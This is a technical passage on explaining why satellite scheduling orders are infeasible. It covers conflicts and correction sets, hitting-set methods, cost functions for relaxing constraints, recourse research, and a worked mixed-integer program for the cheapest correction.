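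The first part is older than the work on planners. Reiter (1987) proved it for broken devices in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. His example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. With the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1, but the circuit returns the opposite. The gates X1 and X2 compute the sum digit, so they cannot both be working. If X1, A2 and O1 all worked, the carry digit would be 1, so they cannot all be working either. Each of these two sets is a conflict. A diagnosis is a minimal set of gates whose failure would account for the observation, and it has to include a gate from each conflict. There are three possible diagnoses: X1 alone is broken, X2 and A2 are broken, or X2 and O1 are broken. In a planning model, assuming that a gate works corresponds to keeping a constraint in force, and a diagnosis corresponds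 to a correction set.

Reiter also proved that a diagnosis exists exactly when the observation is compatible with the device's description, assuming any gate may be broken. For a planner, the corresponding test is whether the plan is feasible with every adjustable limit at its loosest.

Listing all conflicts is often impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Liffiton and Sakallah's program first finds the correction sets, in order of increasing size starting from one constraint, and then derives the conflicts from them. This order is easier because a single plan that satisfies the remaining constraints proves that a correction set works, while proving a conflict requires showing that no plan satisfies all of its constraints.

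An explanation can also draw on the second part of the duality. *Counterfactual* questions call for a cheap correction, but somebody who only wants to understand a rejection may prefer the conflict that is easiest to follow. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) builds on the duality to find the best conflict under a given cost function. (CSPs are constraint satisfaction problems, which ask for any plan that obeys the rules.)

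### Finding the cheapest correction from conflicts

If each constraint $i$ has a cost $w_i$ for relaxing it, the cheapest correction is the hitting set with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{z}\; \sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in K} z_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every conflict } K, \quad z_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the operator relaxes constraint $i$ and 0 if not. Each conflict adds a rule that she must relax at least one of its constraints. In the example, the costs are 8 for $c$, 50 for $k$ and 20 for $m$, and the rules are $z_c + z_m \ge 1$ and $z_k + z_m \ge 1$.

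The method starts with no known conflicts. In each round, it finds the cheapest hitting set of the conflicts found so far, relaxes the constraints in that set, and tests whether the requested plan has become feasible. If it has not, the deletion algorithm or QuickXplain extracts a new conflict from the constraints still in force, and the next round begins.

| Conflicts known | Cheapest hitting set | Cost | Is A possible? |
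|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | No; new conflict $\{c, m\}$ |
| $\{c, m\}$ | $\{c\}$ | 8 | No; new conflict $\{k, m\}$ |
| $\{c, m\}$, $\{k, m\}$ | $\{m\}$ | 20 | Yes |

In the second round, the method tries the same useless change the operator tried, but only in the computer. In the third round, it drops that change because the cheapest set of changes that hits both conflicts does not include it.

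The result is the cheapest correction even if the model contains conflicts that the method never found. Every correction has to hit all the known conflicts, so none can cost less than the cheapest set that hits them. Once that set also makes the plan feasible, it is itself a correction, and therefore the cheapest one.

Chinneck credits this approach for infeasible linear models to Parker and Ryan, who used it in the 1990s to remove as few constraints as possible. The hitting-set problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large instance quickly. But Karp (2010), in *Implicit Hitting Set Problems, Multi-Genome Alignment and Colorful Connected Subgraphs*, notes that in practice a greedy method gives good approximate answers and that exact ones can usually be computed fairly efficiently. The same loop is used in solvers for maximum satisfiability, which means giving up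 the logical conditions with the smallest total weight so that the rest can hold. *Unifying SAT-Based Approaches to Maximum Satisfiability Solving* describes these solvers as competitive with the other leading approaches, although the fastest approach varies with the type of problem.

The formula has a weakness when applied to planning, because it treats a constraint as either in force or removed at a fixed cost. Operators mostly want to loosen a limit by some amount, at a cost that depends on that amount. The costs of 8 and 20 were known only because we had already calculated how far each limit had to move. In a larger model, the required amount may depend on the other changes and on which orders share the satellite's memory.

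Dev Gupta and colleagues address this by letting each constraint have several weaker versions, so that it can be relaxed as well as kept or removed. For example, "greater than" can become "greater than or equal to" before it disappears. The hitting-set method can do the same if we split a limit into steps. The margin becomes a series of constraints, "at least 1.0 GB", "at least 0.9 GB" and so on, each of which costs 10 to remove. Removing the first two leaves a margin of 0.8 GB, at a cost of 20. The cloud limit becomes a series of one-point steps that cost 1 each.

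Splitting the limits into steps gives the right answer but multiplies the conflicts. Eight steps of the cloud limit, from 20% to 27%, exclude the 28% forecast, and two steps of the margin exclude the image. Each of the two margin steps conflicts with all eight cloud steps and with the missing contact, which makes 18 conflicts instead of two. When many limits can move gradually, it is usually more convenient to make the amounts variables in the optimisation model. Khan proposes this for continuous settings such as cloud limits, and trying all combinations when there are only a few discrete options.

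### Khan's experiment

Khan tested the conflicts on one small scheduling problem with three radar satellites in real orbits, ten orders and a 12-hour horizon. The only ground station was Svalbard, in the Arctic. Two of the satellites never pass within reach of it, so they had no contacts. The third, in a near-polar orbit, had four. The satellites' memory was 80% full at the start, which left 1.6 GB free, and every image needed 1.8 GB. The model had 110 constraints, each with a label such as "storage" or "downlink" so that software could translate a conflict into terms an operator understands.

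The planner scheduled one order. Two more were feasible, but the planner chose others over them. The remaining seven were infeasible. Khan extracted a conflict for each, and the only causes were missing contacts and full memory. Radar works through cloud, so the test did not use the cloud limit, the setting that Khan considers easy to change.

The seven conflicts contained 15 constraints in total, two or three each. Khan checked that each constraint belonged to the model under the right label, that each conflict was infeasible as a whole, and that every constraint was necessary to the conflict. All 15 passed. As Khan says, the algorithm guarantees these results, so the check mainly shows that the program implements it correctly.

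The same applies to the stability test. Khan ran the problem with eight random seeds and got identical explanations in all 28 pairs of runs. The seed does not affect whether a feasible plan exists, so the deletion algorithm makes the same decisions each time. The order of the constraints could change the result, but the test did not vary it. With order A, the same model gives $\{c, m\}$ or $\{k, m\}$ depending on which constraint comes first.

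The test of corrections is more informative, because relaxing the constraints in a conflict is not guaranteed to make the order schedulable. For each of the seven orders, Khan relaxed the kinds of constraint in its conflict, by adding storage capacity or inserting an artificial ground contact, and solved again. All seven became schedulable. The breadth of these changes probably helped. Extra capacity on a satellite loosens the storage rule at every moment of the schedule, so it can remove many conflicts at once.

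Khan states that the experiments did not test the full inverse problem with operational costs. The corrections came from the labels in each conflict, without using costs or comparing alternatives. The seven successes therefore support the diagnoses but are not evidence that the method finds the cheapest change.

#### The comparison with a simpler explainer

Khan also built a simpler explainer to represent existing tools that examine the finished schedule without access to the model. For each rejected order, it lists what blocks each possible imaging pass and reports the obstacles for the pass that has the fewest. Khan treated the conflicts as the correct answers and counted two kinds of error.

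The simpler explainer listed an irrelevant cause for two of the seven orders, ORD-03 and ORD-04. Full memory alone blocked them, but the explainer also listed a missing contact. Arranging a contact would not have helped, since the image still would not have fit. Khan attributes the error to the candidate satellites having no access to the ground station, but this explanation is incomplete. The model forbids any picture without a later contact, so if no candidate had access, storage could not have been the only cause. Since extra storage freed both orders, at least one possible pass must have had a contact after it.

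Three other orders could each be photographed by a satellite that had no contact or by the near-polar satellite, which lacked enough free memory. The conflict contains both obstacles, but the simpler explainer reported only the missing contact. Khan considers this the more consequential error and warns in the introduction that incomplete lists of causes lead to corrections that have no effect.

That warning does not fit these three orders. Khan also writes that removing either obstacle makes the order schedulable by the other type of satellite. If so, the only conflict is {missing contact, full memory}, and each obstacle is a correction set by itself. An operator who trusted the simpler explainer and added a contact would get the order scheduled, assuming the satellite has room for the image (Khan does not say whether all three started 80% full). But she would not learn that she could free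 memory instead, which could matter a great deal because Khan counts a new contact among the expensive changes.

A correct conflict can still lead to the useless correction in the warning. The set $\{c, m\}$ for order A would pass all of Khan's checks: both constraints are in the model, together they make A impossible, and neither can be dropped. Raising the cloud limit would still leave A impossible. To avoid this, an explanation has to account for all the conflicts or, more simply, present a correction that has been tested by solving the model again.

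The comparison is also small. It covers seven orders in one problem, which Khan designed to produce these combinations of obstacles, and it tests an explainer written for the comparison rather than an existing tool. Khan acknowledges that a version of the explainer that examined every possible pass would make fewer errors of the first kind, though it would still not prove that the obstacles it lists are jointly responsible.

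#### Running times

On the test problem, computing the schedule took 6 milliseconds and extracting all seven conflicts took 440 milliseconds. Khan then measured larger artificial problems, without checking whether the explanations were correct. With ten satellites and five ground stations, extracting one conflict took 176 milliseconds for 25 orders and 11.3 seconds for 200, because a larger model has more constraints to test. Explaining every infeasible order in the 200-order problem took 14 minutes, although computing the schedule never took more than 210 milliseconds.

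Adding satellites made each conflict slower to extract but left fewer orders to explain. With 50 orders, increasing the number of satellites from 5 to 30 raised the time per conflict from 508 milliseconds to 4.1 seconds and reduced the number of infeasible orders from 30 to 7. The total time stayed below 30 seconds.

These figures are for one conflict per order. The hitting-set method may need several conflicts, plus a test after each round. In the 200-order problem, explaining an order with two conflicts, like A, would take at least 20 seconds or so, which is acceptable for a single question from an operator. Explaining a whole batch could take much longer than 14 minutes on one processor, but the orders are independent, so several computers can share the work.

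## What a change costs

Cutting the storage margin is the lowest-cost correction for order A only because the example assigns a cost of 10 to each 0.1 GB of margin. The cut costs 20, compared with 58 for relaxing the cloud limit and adding a contact. An operator who has seen a satellite run out of memory might set the cost at 40 per 0.1 GB. With the same satellites, orders and forecast, the cut would then cost 80, and relaxing the cloud limit and adding a contact would be the lowest-cost correction. The two corrections cost the same at 29 per 0.1 GB.

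Khan says that the cost functions $w_i$ encode domain knowledge but does not specify any. The operator has to choose each function's shape and the numbers in it, and either choice can change the answer.

### Shapes of cost function

The two routes for A can't be combined, so they don't show most of the differences between shapes. Suppose that satellite 2 also keeps a reserve for telemetry, the data about its own condition, and that the operator can reduce this reserve at a cost of 15 per 0.1 GB. The 0.2 GB for A's image can now come from the margin, the telemetry reserve or both. In the table, $w_i$ is the cost per 0.1 GB, $f_i$ is a fixed charge (the same for both reserves), and $z_i$ is 1 if parameter $i$ changes and 0 if not.

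| Cost | Formula | From the margin | From the telemetry reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i w_i \lvert\Delta_i\rvert$ | 0.2 GB | nothing |
| Fixed charge | $\sum_i f_i z_i$ | 0.2 GB or more | nothing (or the reverse) |
| Largest single change | $\max_i w_i \lvert\Delta_i\rvert$ | 0.12 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Weighted squares | $\sum_i w_i \Delta_i^2$ | 0.12 GB | 0.08 GB |

A weighted sum concentrates the change in few parameters. Each tenth of a gigabyte taken from the margin costs 10, however much the operator has already taken, so the cheapest correction leaves the telemetry reserve alone until the margin reaches its limit. If the changes are squared, each further bit costs more than the last. Taking all 0.2 GB from the margin then costs $10 \times 2^2 = 40$, whereas the split in the table costs $14.4 + 9.6 = 24$. Squares tend to produce many small changes, which suits settings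 where a small deviation is harmless and a large one dangerous, but is inconvenient if every change needs approval.

Minimising the largest change gives the same split here, since it makes both changes cost 12. In the original example, however, it can allow a larger change than necessary. On the route through window 1, the contact costs 50 and sets the maximum, so raising the cloud limit by 20 points instead of the necessary 8 adds nothing to the cost, and a solver may return either. A second step fixes this by minimising the sum among all the corrections with the lowest maximum.

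A fixed charge ignores the size of a change, so cutting 0.2 GB costs the same as cutting 0.5 GB. In the original example it makes the margin cut cheaper, because that is one change and the route through window 1 is two. This would be true even if the margin were priced at 40 per 0.1 GB. Adding a fixed charge to a price per unit is often more realistic. If every change also needs an approval that costs 10, the margin cut comes to 30 and the route through window 1 to 78, and the break-even price rises from 29 to 34. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026), a method for explaining classifiers, similarly adds the number of changed values to a distance.

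All these formulas ignore the direction of a change. If moving a ground contact to a later time means paying overtime and moving it to an earlier time does not, the cost needs two prices:

$$w_i^{+}\max(\Delta_i, 0) + w_i^{-}\max(-\Delta_i, 0).$$

In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2021), a change has a cost between 0 and 1 if the person could make it. If she could not, its cost is infinite, which rules it out.

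When a parameter has only a few possible values, the cost of each can be listed in a table. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, calculate a cost $c_{jk}$ in advance for each permitted value $k$ of each variable $j$, and the solver picks at most one value per variable. The costs can follow any pattern. For example, 0.1 GB of margin might cost 5, 0.2 GB might cost 20 and 0.3 GB might cost 90, and a contact might have a different cost at each ground station.

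A lexicographic order ranks the kinds of change, so it needs no exchange rates between them. If the operator's rule is to change the margin only when nothing else works, the correction for A is to change the cloud limit and add the contact, however large those changes are. If the rule is to avoid new contacts, the correction is to change the margin.

### Ready-made costs in solvers

Commercial solvers can relax an infeasible model automatically. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* describes three measures of the violations to minimise: their sum, the sum of their squares, and their number. In its example, the model minimises $x + y$ when $x = y$, $x$ is a whole number between 1 and 2, and $y$ is at least 3. The smallest possible sum of violations is 1, and several repairs achieve it, such as $x = y = 2$ and $x = y = 3$. An option called minrelax then uses the original objective to choose the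 best of these repairs, which is $x = y = 2$ with a value of 4. This is also a lexicographic order, with the violations ahead of the objective. Applied to order A, it would choose the margin cut for 20 because that saves 38 over the other route, even though the other route raises the schedule's score from 3 to 9.

These tools assign weights to constraints, whereas operators change parameters, and one parameter can appear in many constraints. The storage rule, for example, applies after every pass. If satellite 2 has four more imaging passes between A's picture and its next contact, the missing 0.2 GB violates the rule five times. A weighted sum of violations would then be 100 instead of 20, and the solver would recommend window 1. IBM's *IloCplex Relaxation*, which documents the CPLEX solver, describes a partial remedy. Users can group constraints, and under the counting options the whole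 group adds one unit to the total. Writing the margin as a single variable in all the storage rules avoids the problem, because the change then has one size and one weight.

AIMMS's *Feasopt (Feasibility Relaxation)* explains that CPLEX users enter a preference value $p$ for each relaxation, and the penalty is $1/p$. An operator who enters 40 for the margin and 1 for the cloud limit, intending to protect the margin, instead gives it one-fortieth of the cloud limit's penalty.

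The choice of cost function also affects how hard the problem is to solve. A weighted sum of absolute changes can keep a linear problem linear, as *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) shows for linear classifiers. Counting the changes instead turns it into a mixed-integer program. In linear planning models, a cost computed column by column has a further computational advantage, which is discussed with the methods for linear models.

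### The problem of units

Without prices, a distance that adds unlike quantities depends on the units they are stored in. The route through window 1 counts as 9 (8 percentage points and 1 contact), and the margin cut counts as 0.2 when the margin is in gigabytes. If the operator writes the margin in megabytes, the cut counts as 200, and the route through window 1 becomes the smaller change.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrate the effect on data about law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year results from a student's race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest change that would make the prediction exactly average. For one student with an above-average prediction, three distances gave these answers:

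| Distance | Grade average (now 3.7) | Exam score (now 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, no scaling | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

Grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so without scaling, even a change to an impossible grade average looks small. In the last row, only the exam score moves, which also shows how measuring absolute changes concentrates the change in few features.

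The median absolute deviation in that row measures how much a variable typically differs between people. It is the median of people's distances from the variable's median. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by this number, so a counterfactual can change a variable that differs widely by a large amount and still count as close to the original. They prefer this measure to the standard deviation because a few extreme values hardly affect it.

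Planners seldom have a comparable population. A satellite operator, for example, has one storage margin, which may never have changed. Its median absolute deviation is then 0, and dividing by it makes the cost of any change infinite. The same happens with a yes-or-no setting, such as an extra contact, if the operator has used it less than half the time.

The other common remedy is to divide each change by the parameter's permitted range. In the example, the cloud limit moves 8 of 20 permitted points and the margin 0.2 of 0.5 GB, so both count as 0.4. The contact moves from 0 to 1, its whole range, and counts as 1. The margin cut is therefore the smaller correction, at 0.4 against 1.4 for the contact and cloud limit together. It would be smaller whatever the figures were, because a change to one parameter never counts as more than 1, and the contact alone already counts as 1. Range scaling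 makes the result independent of units, but it also gives the contact a weight that nobody chose.

### What recourse research offers

Algorithmic recourse, a branch of machine learning, is the study of what a person could change to reverse a model's decision about her, such as a refused loan. Researchers in this field have studied costs in more depth than those who work on planners, and some of their ideas also apply to planning.

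Ustun and colleagues measure changes by percentile. $Q_j(x)$ is the share of the population whose value of variable $j$ is at most $x$, and their cost for auditing a model is the largest shift:

$$\max_j \left|Q_j(x_j + a_j) - Q_j(x_j)\right|,$$

where $a_j$ is the change in variable $j$. A minimum cost of 0.25 means that no successful change moves every variable by less than 25 percentiles. For advice to individuals, they propose a sum of logarithms instead:

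$$\sum_j \log\frac{1-Q_j(x_j)}{1-Q_j(x_j+a_j)}.$$

The article prints the fraction upside down, which would give improvements a negative cost. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile has a cost of $\log 2$, about 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th has a cost of about 0.11. This reflects the idea that a change is harder when few people have made it.

Percentiles need a population, so they suit planners that compare people or firms, such as a hospital with thousands of acuity scores or a food agency with many suppliers' prices. They are of little use for one satellite's margin. The auditing idea applies more widely. Ustun and colleagues trained a credit model without applicants under 35 and found that the median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66, against 0.14 under a model trained on everyone. An operator could likewise calculate the lowest-cost correction for every rejected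 order and check whether some customers are consistently much further from a place in the schedule than others.

The concern about causal links applies less directly to planning, because a planner's model already contains many of them. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, criticise advice to raise both salary and savings, since savings depend on salary. Wachter and colleagues had treated the variables as independent, and argued that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that people can check their data for errors without one. When the operator adds a contact to the satellite model, the storage rule accounts for the memory the contact frees, so no separate causal model is needed. The links that affect costs are mostly outside the model. For instance, one phone call to a ground station might secure two contacts, so the second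 would add almost no cost.

Budde and colleagues also separate hard limits, which exclude a change, from soft preferences, which only penalize it. In their experiments, hard limits reduced the success of the recommendations more, but soft preferences did not keep out the least-wanted changes. Soft preferences would have the same limitation in a planner. If the operator sets a penalty of 1,000 for each 0.1 GB cut from the margin and no ground station has a free slot, the solver will still recommend cutting the margin, because no other change works. If nobody may cut the margin, the change space should exclude that cut.

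### Where the prices come from

Expert judgement is the simplest source. Ustun and colleagues suggest that an expert rate the difficulty of each change relative to a baseline. If the cloud limit is the baseline in the example, 0.1 GB of margin is as bad as 10 points of cloud, and a contact is as bad as 50. The figure for the contact looks doubtful, because the cloud limit is allowed to rise by at most 20 points and no operator has ever had to choose between a contact and 50 points of cloud.

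The costs of different changes can be compared in money. Some changes have a known price, while others need an estimate of risk. Suppose that accepting 8 more points of cloud raises the chance of a useless picture by 5 percentage points, and that the picture sells for $2,000. The expected loss is $100. Pricing the memory margin would require estimates of the chance of an overflow and the value of the data lost, and if overflows are rare, there may be no good estimate of that chance.

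Prices can also be inferred from past decisions, by assuming that each decision was the cheapest available and finding prices that would make it so. This is itself an inverse problem. If the operator once paid 50 for a contact to avoid cutting the margin by 0.2 GB, she valued 0.1 GB at 25 or more. If she later made the same cut to avoid paying 100 for two contacts, she valued it at 50 or less. The range from 25 to 50 includes the break-even price of 29, so these decisions do not settle what to do about A. *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (2025) applies the idea to new choices. People say which of two feasible actions they prefer, and the method looks for an objective that would reproduce their answers.

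A well-chosen question can cut the remaining range in half, so five would narrow a range of 25 to less than 1. Learning several prices takes more questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that learning $d$ weights to within an error of $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ pairwise questions. Some methods also assume perfect answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) requires one true utility function and no errors, but an operator may well answer differently at the start and end of a night shift.

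The best evidence on whose weights to use when measuring a change comes from Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They showed 20 people pairs of ways to get a rejected loan approved. In each pair, one option was closer by plain distance, scaled by range, and the other was closer by a distance with weights the researchers had set. People chose the option closer by the researchers' weights in only 36% of cases. In a second study, the researchers estimated personal weights for 41 people from 25 such choices each. In new pairs, participants chose the option closer by their own weights over the one closer by plain distance 80% of the time.

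Participants also had limits beyond which they rejected a change outright. One would not consider an income rise of more than 20%, because it would mean changing jobs. A model that combined these limits with the personal weights predicted 27 of 32 choices, but the researchers had built it from the same data. The decisions were also hypothetical, and many participants came through student mailing lists.

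Unlike a group of loan applicants, an operations team can agree on one set of weights. Still, weights set by outsiders did worse than no weights at all, which is a reason to get weights from the people who bear the consequences. Those people may gain by misstating their preferences, however. Budde and colleagues assume that people state their preferences truthfully, because a loan applicant who misstates them only gets worse advice. But if the engineer responsible for the storage margin puts a high weight on changing it, the solver will leave it alone and change somebody else's requirement instead.

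### Several answers instead of one

A solver that reports a minimum cost of 20 has proved that no allowed correction has a lower total, given the cost assigned to each change. If those costs were guesses, the result looks more precise than it is. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that the cost depends heavily on the application and must be chosen carefully, yet many software packages default to a standard mathematical distance.

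One reply is to report how wrong the prices would have to be for a different correction to be cheapest. In the example, if only one price changes at a time, the margin cut remains cheapest as long as 0.1 GB costs less than 29 and the contact costs more than 12. The price of cloud doesn't matter, because the contact alone already costs more than the margin cut. The operator therefore needs only a rough idea of the other two prices.

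Another option is to show every Pareto-optimal correction without assigning costs to the changes. A correction is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

| Correction | Cloud limit | Margin | New contacts | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the margin | no change | −0.2 GB | 0 | A only, score 3 |
| Use window 1 | +8 points | no change | 1 | A and B, score 9 |

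The list omits cutting the margin by 0.3 GB because cutting it by 0.2 GB has the same effect. The table also includes the schedule's score, which may matter more to the operator than the size of any change.

Khan mentions such a menu as an option. de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, compute one for classifiers, using the average scaled change, the largest change and the number of changes as separate measures. They argue that no single measure fits everyone. Trying many sets of weights can miss some undominated corrections. Suppose one correction takes team X 10 hours, another takes team Y 10 hours, and a third takes each team 6 hours. All three are undominated, but a weighted sum never selects the third, whatever an hour of each team's time is worth, because one of the others is always cheaper.

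In a large model, the full list of options may be too long to read. Yadav and colleagues choose a short list by drawing many plausible cost functions at random. They find the lowest cost in each set of options under each function, then pick the set for which this lowest cost is smallest on average. Suppose 0.1 GB of margin could cost anything from 10 to 50, with each value equally likely. The margin cut then costs 60 on average, and the route through window 1 costs 58. If the operator sees both and takes the lower-cost one once she knows the cost of margin, the average falls to about 49. In a test, participants preferred the options from this method 57% of the time and those from Ustun and colleagues' method 25% of the time.

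Ustun and colleagues build their lists by solving repeatedly, each time excluding the combination of variables just found. For order A, this would first return the margin cut, at a cost of 20. Next would come the margin cut with an unnecessary one-point rise in the cloud limit, at 21, because that is a different combination. The list would then give the margin cut with a priority increase at 35, and with both additions at 36, before reaching window 1 at 58. A planner's menu needs a stricter rule that also excludes any combination containing an earlier one, which leaves exactly the two corrections in the table. In the version with two reserves, however, the stricter rule would hide the option of taking a little from each.

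## Finding the cheapest correction with a mixed-integer program

Once every change has a cost, a solver can search for the cheapest correction directly. Khan suggests a mixed-integer program for this but does not write one out. The program adapts the planner's own model by adding the request as a rule, turning the adjustable numbers into variables, and minimising the cost of changing them instead of maximising the schedule's score.

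### Limits

The easiest numbers to free are limits on the right-hand side of a rule. Satellite 2 has 1.6 GB of usable memory and A's image needs 1.8 GB. Let $x_2$ be 1 if satellite 2 photographs A in window 2, and 0 if not. The storage rule $1.8\,x_2 \le 1.6$ becomes

$$1.8\,x_2 \le 1.6 + \Delta_{\text{margin}}, \qquad 0 \le \Delta_{\text{margin}} \le 0.5.$$

The new variable is a slack variable, the amount by which the schedule may exceed the old limit. Here it is the memory taken from the safety margin. The objective adds a penalty of 100 for each gigabyte taken, so the solver takes no more than the schedule needs. The upper bound of 0.5 comes from the change space.

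This slack only needs to go one way, since tightening a limit never makes a schedule possible. Other settings can usefully move in both directions, such as the start of a ground contact, and their cost depends on the absolute value $|\Delta|$. An absolute value is not linear, but a variable $t$ with the two rules

$$t \ge \Delta, \qquad t \ge -\Delta$$

can replace it in the objective. Minimising pushes $t$ down until it meets the larger of the two, which is $|\Delta|$. If earlier and later have different prices, one writes $\Delta = \Delta^+ - \Delta^-$, with both parts at least 0, and prices each part separately.

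### Options and fixed charges

Let $z$ be 1 if the operator buys an extra contact and 0 otherwise, and add $50z$ to the cost. The contact rule for window 1 becomes $x_1 \le z$, where $x_1$ is 1 if satellite 1 photographs A. In Khan's full model, the new contact must also appear in the storage rule, where it empties memory for later pictures, and in the rules that stop a satellite from doing two things at once.

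Binary variables can also add a fixed charge to a gradual change. If any cut to the margin needs an approval that costs 10, one adds $\Delta_{\text{margin}} \le 0.5\,u$ and charges $10u$, where $u$ is 0 or 1. A price list, such as 5, 20 and 90 for cuts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 GB, needs one binary variable per line:

$$\Delta_{\text{margin}} = 0.1\,u_1 + 0.2\,u_2 + 0.3\,u_3, \qquad u_1 + u_2 + u_3 \le 1,$$

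with $5u_1 + 20u_2 + 90u_3$ in the objective.

### Coefficients

The size of A's image is harder to free because it multiplies a decision. Suppose the customer would accept an image up to 0.1 GB smaller, and the operator values this concession at 80 per gigabyte. With $\delta$ for the reduction, the storage rule is

$$(1.8 - \delta)\,x_2 \le 1.6 + \Delta_{\text{margin}}.$$

The product $\delta x_2$ contains two unknowns, which a linear rule cannot do. Because $x_2$ is either 0 or 1, however, a new variable $v$ can stand for the product exactly:

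$$0 \le v \le 0.1\,x_2, \qquad \delta - 0.1\,(1 - x_2) \le v \le \delta.$$

The first pair of inequalities forces $v$ to be 0 when $x_2 = 0$, and the second pair forces $v$ to equal $\delta$ when $x_2 = 1$. The storage rule then becomes the linear inequality $1.8\,x_2 - v \le 1.6 + \Delta_{\text{margin}}$. In this version the cheapest correction shrinks the image by 0.1 GB at a cost of 8 and the margin by 0.1 GB at a cost of 10, for a total of 18.

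For any coefficient $a$ between $l$ and $h$ that multiplies a binary $x$, the corresponding inequalities are

$$l\,x \le v \le h\,x, \qquad a - h(1-x) \le v \le a - l(1-x).$$

These inequalities are exact only because $x$ is binary. If $x$ is a quantity, such as grams of wheat, they allow values of $v$ that differ from the product. A heuristic in Chinneck's tutorial uses inequalities of this kind as an approximation for that case.

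### Windows the planner has already deleted

The cloud limit needs more care because Khan's planner has already deleted the windows that exceed it. Khan notes that this does not affect the optimal schedule, since those windows are infeasible anyway. That no longer holds once the limit is a variable rather than fixed at 20%.

A correction program built from the finished model would not contain $x_1$. In the example, nobody would notice the mistake, because the program would still return the margin cut for 20. But if the margin cost 40 per 0.1 GB, it would return the margin cut for 80 instead of the cheaper route for 58. If the margin could not change at all, it would report that no correction exists. Khan's check, which solves the full model again with the proposed changes, would accept the correction costing 80, because cutting the margin does make A possible and the check does not look for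 a cheaper correction.

The program therefore has to restore every window that an allowed setting could reopen. The limit can rise to 40% at most, so windows with a worse forecast can stay deleted. Each restored window gets a rule of its own, which for window 1 is

$$28\,x_1 \le 20 + \Delta_{\text{cloud}}.$$

Contacts that a ground station could add are missing for the same reason, and so are passes shortly after a deadline if the customer might extend it. The modeler must also decide here whether to change a limit everywhere or for one pass. If all the windows share one $\Delta_{\text{cloud}}$, the cloudiest picture in the schedule sets the cost and the others add nothing. If each window has its own, every cloudy picture adds to the cost separately.

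### The example in full

With these pieces, the search for the cheapest way to schedule A is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & \Delta_{\text{cloud}} + 100\,\Delta_{\text{margin}} + 50\,z \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_1 + x_2 = 1, \\
& 28\,x_1 \le 20 + \Delta_{\text{cloud}}, \\
& x_1 \le z, \\
& 1.8\,x_2 \le 1.6 + \Delta_{\text{margin}}, \\
& 0 \le \Delta_{\text{cloud}} \le 20, \quad 0 \le \Delta_{\text{margin}} \le 0.5, \quad x_1, x_2, z \in \{0,1\}.
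\end{aligned}
$$

The first rule puts A into the schedule. If the solver sets $x_1 = 1$, the next two rules require 8 more points of cloud and a contact, for a total of 58. If it sets $x_2 = 1$, the storage rule requires 0.2 GB of margin, for a total of 20, which is the optimum.

Order B is not in the program because nothing requires it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models*, criticise repairs that minimise only the change, since these ignore the planner's goals. Their method treats route length and rule violations as two objectives and returns a range of compromises between them. It uses an evolutionary search, which improves a population of candidate plans step by step but cannot prove that any of them is the best.

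In the satellite program, the minimum score of a relative counterfactual has the same purpose. Let $b$ be 1 if the schedule contains order B, and add

$$b + x_2 \le 1, \qquad 6b + 3(x_1 + x_2) \ge 7.$$

The first rule encodes the overlap between the windows. The second requires a score above the current 6, with all priorities fixed, and the optimum rises to 58. Solving the program once for each minimum score the operator might want gives the cheapest correction for each.

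### Why the way of writing the rules matters

Solvers usually handle whole-number variables by branch and bound. They first solve the relaxation, the same program with fractions allowed. Its optimum is a lower bound on the true optimum, because allowing fractions can never raise the minimum. If a variable that must be 0 or 1 comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and repeats the process in each. It can abandon a branch as soon as the branch's lower bound is no better than the value of a solution it already has. The solver can finish sooner when the bounds are closer to the true optimum.

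The bound for the example is poor:

| Version | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z$ | $\Delta_{\text{cloud}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{margin}}$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Fractions allowed | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 5.56 |
| Fractions allowed, rules rewritten | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 |

In the second row, satellite 2 takes eight ninths of the picture, which needs exactly 1.6 GB. Satellite 1 takes the remaining ninth, and a ninth of a cloudy picture counts as 3.1% cloud, far below the limit. The only correction needed is a ninth of a contact.

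These fractions get through because each rule applies the whole of the old limit to a part of a picture. Two other rules describe the same whole-number choices:

$$\Delta_{\text{cloud}} \ge 8\,x_1, \qquad \Delta_{\text{margin}} \ge 0.2\,x_2.$$

When $x_1 = 1$, the first constraint still requires 8 points, and when $x_1 = 0$ it requires nothing. But a ninth of the picture now needs a ninth of 8 points. Any mixture then costs $58x_1 + 20x_2$, which is lowest at $x_2 = 1$. The relaxation gives 20, and the solver can stop without splitting anything.

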